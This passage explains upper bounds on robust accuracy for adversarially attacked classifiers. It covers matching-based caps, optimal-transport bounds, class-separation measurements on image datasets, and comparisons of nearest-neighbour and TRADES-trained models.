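Take five inputs on a line, with class A at 0, 3 and 8 and class B at 1.5 and 5.

| ε | Linked pairs | Largest matching | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0 and 1.5; 3 and 1.5 | 1 | 80% |
| 1.2 | 0 and 1.5; 3 and 1.5; 3 and 5 | 2 | 60% |

At ε = 0.8 there are two links, but both involve the input at 1.5, so only that input has to fail. A classifier that answers B between 4 and 6.5 and A elsewhere is robustly correct on the other four. At ε = 1.2, the links from 0 to 1.5 and from 3 to 5 share no inputs, so at least two inputs must fail. Always answering A fails only on the two B inputs, so it reaches the cap of 60%.

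A classifier that tells the classes apart can also reach the cap. One that answers B from 3.5 to 6.5 and A elsewhere protects the inputs at 0, 5 and 8 but not those at 1.5 and 3. It protects half of class B, while the constant classifier protects none of it, so a tie with the constant line at the cap does not make a classifier worthless.

The cap is exact for the sample. By König's theorem, the largest matching in a bipartite graph like this one has as many links as there are inputs in the smallest set whose removal leaves no links. Some classifier can be robustly correct on all the inputs that remain. The matching can't have more links than the smaller class has inputs, so the cap never falls below the constant line. The two are equal exactly when every input in the smaller class has a partner in the matching.

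This happens on real data. The blood-transfusion dataset has 748 records of blood donors, and the task is to predict who will give blood again. Of these donors, 570 (76.2%) did not. Vos and Verwer scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and calculated the cap for a range of ℓ∞ radii. At ε = 0.1, no classifier can score better than one that always predicts the majority class.

An earlier paper had used this radius to compare training methods. In *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020), three methods for robust trees scored 76.9%, 76.9% and 76.2% under attack, and ordinary trees scored 76.9%. The paper explained the success of the ordinary trees by features on which the samples lie more than 0.1 apart. The cap points to the opposite explanation. The classes overlap so much at this radius that there is nothing for robust training to gain.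 (The 0.7 points above the majority share amount to about five donors. They do not contradict the cap, because the scores average five trees that were each tested on a different fifth of the data.)

The 2020 paper gave the same explanation for Haberman's dataset of 306 surgery patients. Ordinary trees and two of the robust methods scored 72.2% on it, and the third robust method scored 70.6%. Since 225 of the patients (73.5%) survived for at least five years, a constant classifier that predicts survival beats all four. Listing a constant classifier's score with the others would have exposed both results without any matching.

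Vos and Verwer conclude that choosing radii arbitrarily makes comparisons uninformative. If ε is too small, the attack changes nothing, as on another of their datasets at 0.1, and if it is too large, the best model is trivial. They choose three radii per dataset, at which the cap is 25%, 50% and 75% of the way along its range. For a dataset like the blood donors, the caps would be roughly 82%, 88% and 94% if the cap starts at 100%. Their comparison still includes some constant classifiers because they substituted one whenever certain methods ran out of time.

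### Optimal transport and more than two classes

Bhagoji and colleagues had already proved a more general version of the cap, which covers continuous distributions. It uses optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Moving probability from an input in one class to an input in the other is free if the attacker can make the two coincide, and costs 1 per unit otherwise. If C is the lowest total cost and the classes are equally common, the lowest possible robust risk is

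(1 − C)/2.

If the attacker cannot perturb examples from different classes into the same point, C = 1 and the risk can be zero. C falls to 0 when the attacker can match up the two classes completely, and then no classifier beats a constant. For a finite sample, finding the optimal transport is the same problem as finding the largest matching. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the approach with explicit bounds that use the geometry of high-dimensional data.

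With three or more classes, pairs of inputs are not enough to find the lowest risk. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) also records larger groups of inputs that the attacker can turn into the same point, and finds the lowest risk by linear programming. For example, if the attacker can make three inputs from three classes all coincide, at most one can be classified correctly, so the lowest risk is 2/3, the same as a constant classifier's. If the attacker can make any two coincide but never all three, a classifier with fixed answers still gets at most one right. A classifier that picks at random between the two classes wherever two inputs can coincide is right half the time on each input, which lowers the risk to 1/2. With many classes, a matching on pairs still gives a valid upper limit on accuracy, but that limit may be higher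 than any classifier can reach.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied their bound to 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞ attacks, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were of little interest. For ℓ2 attacks, they found a gap between the bound and adversarially trained networks that widened with the radius, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

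They suggest that training fails when many attacked images end up close to the boundary. This does not explain why training failed first on CIFAR-10. They calculate that an attacker needs a much larger radius on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets to reduce the best possible classifier to chance, so more robustness was possible there, even though the training method achieved less.

### The case that the conflict is avoidable

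Some researchers argue that the examples above have little relevance to the tasks used to test defences. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to radius r.

The classifier gives each input the label of the class whose nearest possible member is closest. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A change of size r moves it at most r away from its own class and leaves it at least r from the others, so its label stays the same. The distances can also serve as scores for a certificate, because each changes by at most as much as the input moves. A gap of 2r between the two smallest distances therefore certifies a radius of r.

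Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four image collections. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet's classes. The distances are in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column gives half the smallest distance within the training set.

| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes, training set | Smallest distance, test image to training image of another class | Radius without overlap, training set |
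|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues left out three of SVHN's 73,257 images, two of which were copies of the same picture with different labels. Restricted ImageNet has a handful of similar exceptions. Otherwise, the usual radii are well below the point where the perturbation regions around differently labeled images overlap. The highest possible robust accuracy on these images is therefore 100%, while a constant classifier gets 10% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the regions are still separate at 0.3, a common radius in certified training, but at 0.4 they overlap for at least one pair of training images.

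Yang and colleagues use these measurements to answer an example by Tsipras and colleagues in which any classifier with high clean accuracy must do badly under attack. In that example, one feature usually matches the label, and many weak features are Gaussian with mean r or −r, depending on the class. The classes overlap, and the result holds only for attacks of size 2r or more, which are large enough to swap the means of the weak features. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness seen in image classification is not intrinsic.

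Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that an adversarial example is supposed to make a classifier wrong. If two natural inputs with different labels are almost identical, changing one into the other leads to a different but equally valid label. On this view, a robustness test makes sense only where classes are separated, and the striped example tests something else. The argument is sound for the stripes but applies less well to the blood donors. Donors with nearly the same records do behave differently, and someone might still want predictions that a small false entry cannot change.

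Mangal and colleagues also write that without separation there is "always an inherent trade-off" between robustness and accuracy. This is true only in the first of the two senses above. Balanced Gaussian classes overlap, but the same classifier is best for both robustness and accuracy.

### A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn

Yang and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the separation argument. They measured samples, but the theorem covers every input that could occur. Pairs of images that are close together but have different labels may exist and be too rare to appear in the sample. They reply that such pairs would then hardly affect test accuracy either.

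A more serious limitation is that we can infer little about new images from separation. If someone assigned CIFAR-10's labels at random, images with different labels would still be just as far apart, except for near-duplicates. Some classifier would still be perfectly robust on that sample, but no method could beat a constant classifier on new images. Separation removes one obstacle to robustness, but the right boundary may still be impossible to learn from the available data.

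Hagai and Weiss (2024) test this directly in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*. Their classifier gives each image the label of the closest training image in ℓ2 distance. If the classes are separated, it is provably robust on the training set, and with unlimited training data it would also be provably robust on new images. They tried it on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and compared it with a network trained by TRADES against ℓ∞ attacks, with settings chosen for each pair. The table gives average accuracies.

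| Classifier | Clean test images | ℓ∞ radius 8/255, training | ℓ∞ radius 8/255, test | ℓ2 radius 1.74, training | ℓ2 radius 1.74, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 75.1% | 100% | 58.8% | 100% | 53.0% |
| TRADES | 92.7% | 74.6% | 73.4% | 29.3% | 27.9% |
| Ordinary network | 86.0% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Constant classifier | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors on the training images but is only three points better than a constant classifier on new ones under the ℓ2 attack. For a quarter of clean test images, the closest training image belongs to the wrong class. The classes are separated, but images within a class are also far apart, so the training set doesn't cover most of the space between the classes. Hagai and Weiss use the rule to show how narrow the robustness from adversarial training is, since TRADES drops far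 below the constant classifier when the attack changes from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. They do not recommend the nearest-neighbour rule for classifying images by their pixels.

Yang and colleagues found a similar failure to generalize in networks. The table shows results on ten-class CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.031. The accuracies under attack were measured with PGD, so true robustness may be lower. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorization.

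| Training | Clean test images | Under attack, training images | Under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |

The ordinary network has a natural error of 6.2% and a boundary error of 93.8%, so its robust accuracy is zero, ten points below that of a constant classifier. The robustly trained networks stay far above the constant classifier. Without dropout, they are robust on more than 90% of their training images, so neither network size nor overlap between classes limits their robustness. They lose about half of that robustness on new images, and dropout recovers a few points. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which studies networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, likewise concludes that the difficulty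 is learning robust classifiers that generalize.

Poor generalization is not the whole explanation, however. In Hagai and Weiss's experiments, TRADES did about equally well on training and test images, and it failed on a quarter of the training images under the attack it was trained against.

A certified defence also needs a proof of robustness that can be computed, which a robust classifier may lack. Mangal and colleagues cite a result by Leino that, for any separated data, there is a function whose margin divided by its Lipschitz constant equals the exact distance to the boundary everywhere. In principle, a simple Lipschitz check can therefore certify the full radius. But a standard network needs more capacity to approximate this function than to represent a boundary that is merely robust, and Mangal and colleagues concede that the function may not be practical to learn. They take its existence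 as a reason for optimism about Lipschitz methods, though it does not predict how well those methods will do on a given dataset.

### Data or method

The matching cap helps explain why a defence fails to beat a constant classifier. If the cap is at the constant line, the data make it impossible for any classifier to do better at that radius. If the defence is below the line but the cap is well above it, the cause is the training, the amount of training data or the certificate.

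Hagai and Weiss's nearest-neighbour rule was robust on all CIFAR-10 training images, for every pair of classes, at an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. That is possible only if no two training images from different classes are within 3.48 of each other, so the cap on robust accuracy for the training images is 100% at every radius up to 1.74. Overlap between images of different classes therefore cannot explain why the certified accuracy of Gaussian training at σ = 1 falls below the constant line at about 1.70.

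| Case | Defence | Constant line | Cap | Source of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, radius equal to their width | 0% | 50% | 50% | Data, for any lead over the line; method, for falling below it |
| Blood donors, ℓ∞ radius 0.1 | 76–77% | 76.2% | 76.2% | Data |
| Gaussian classes, 90/10, ε = 1.5, threshold best on clean data | 81.6% | 90% | 90.1% | Method, though the data allow a lead of only 0.1 points |
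| CIFAR-10 pairs, ℓ2 radius 1.74, TRADES | 27.9% | 50% | 100% on training images | Method: trained against a different attack |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 1.74, Gaussian training | about 9.4% certified | 10% | 100% on training images | Method: training or certificate |

A cap computed from a sample tends to overestimate the cap for the population. A larger sample contains more close pairs, and on average the best classifier for a sample does better on it than any single classifier can do on the whole distribution. A cap at the constant line is therefore strong evidence that the radius is too large for the data, while a cap of 100% shows only that the sample contains no conflicts. The cap also depends on the features. The blood donor data has four, and an extra measurement that separated the two groups by more than a fifth of its range would raise the cap at ε = 0.1 to 100%.
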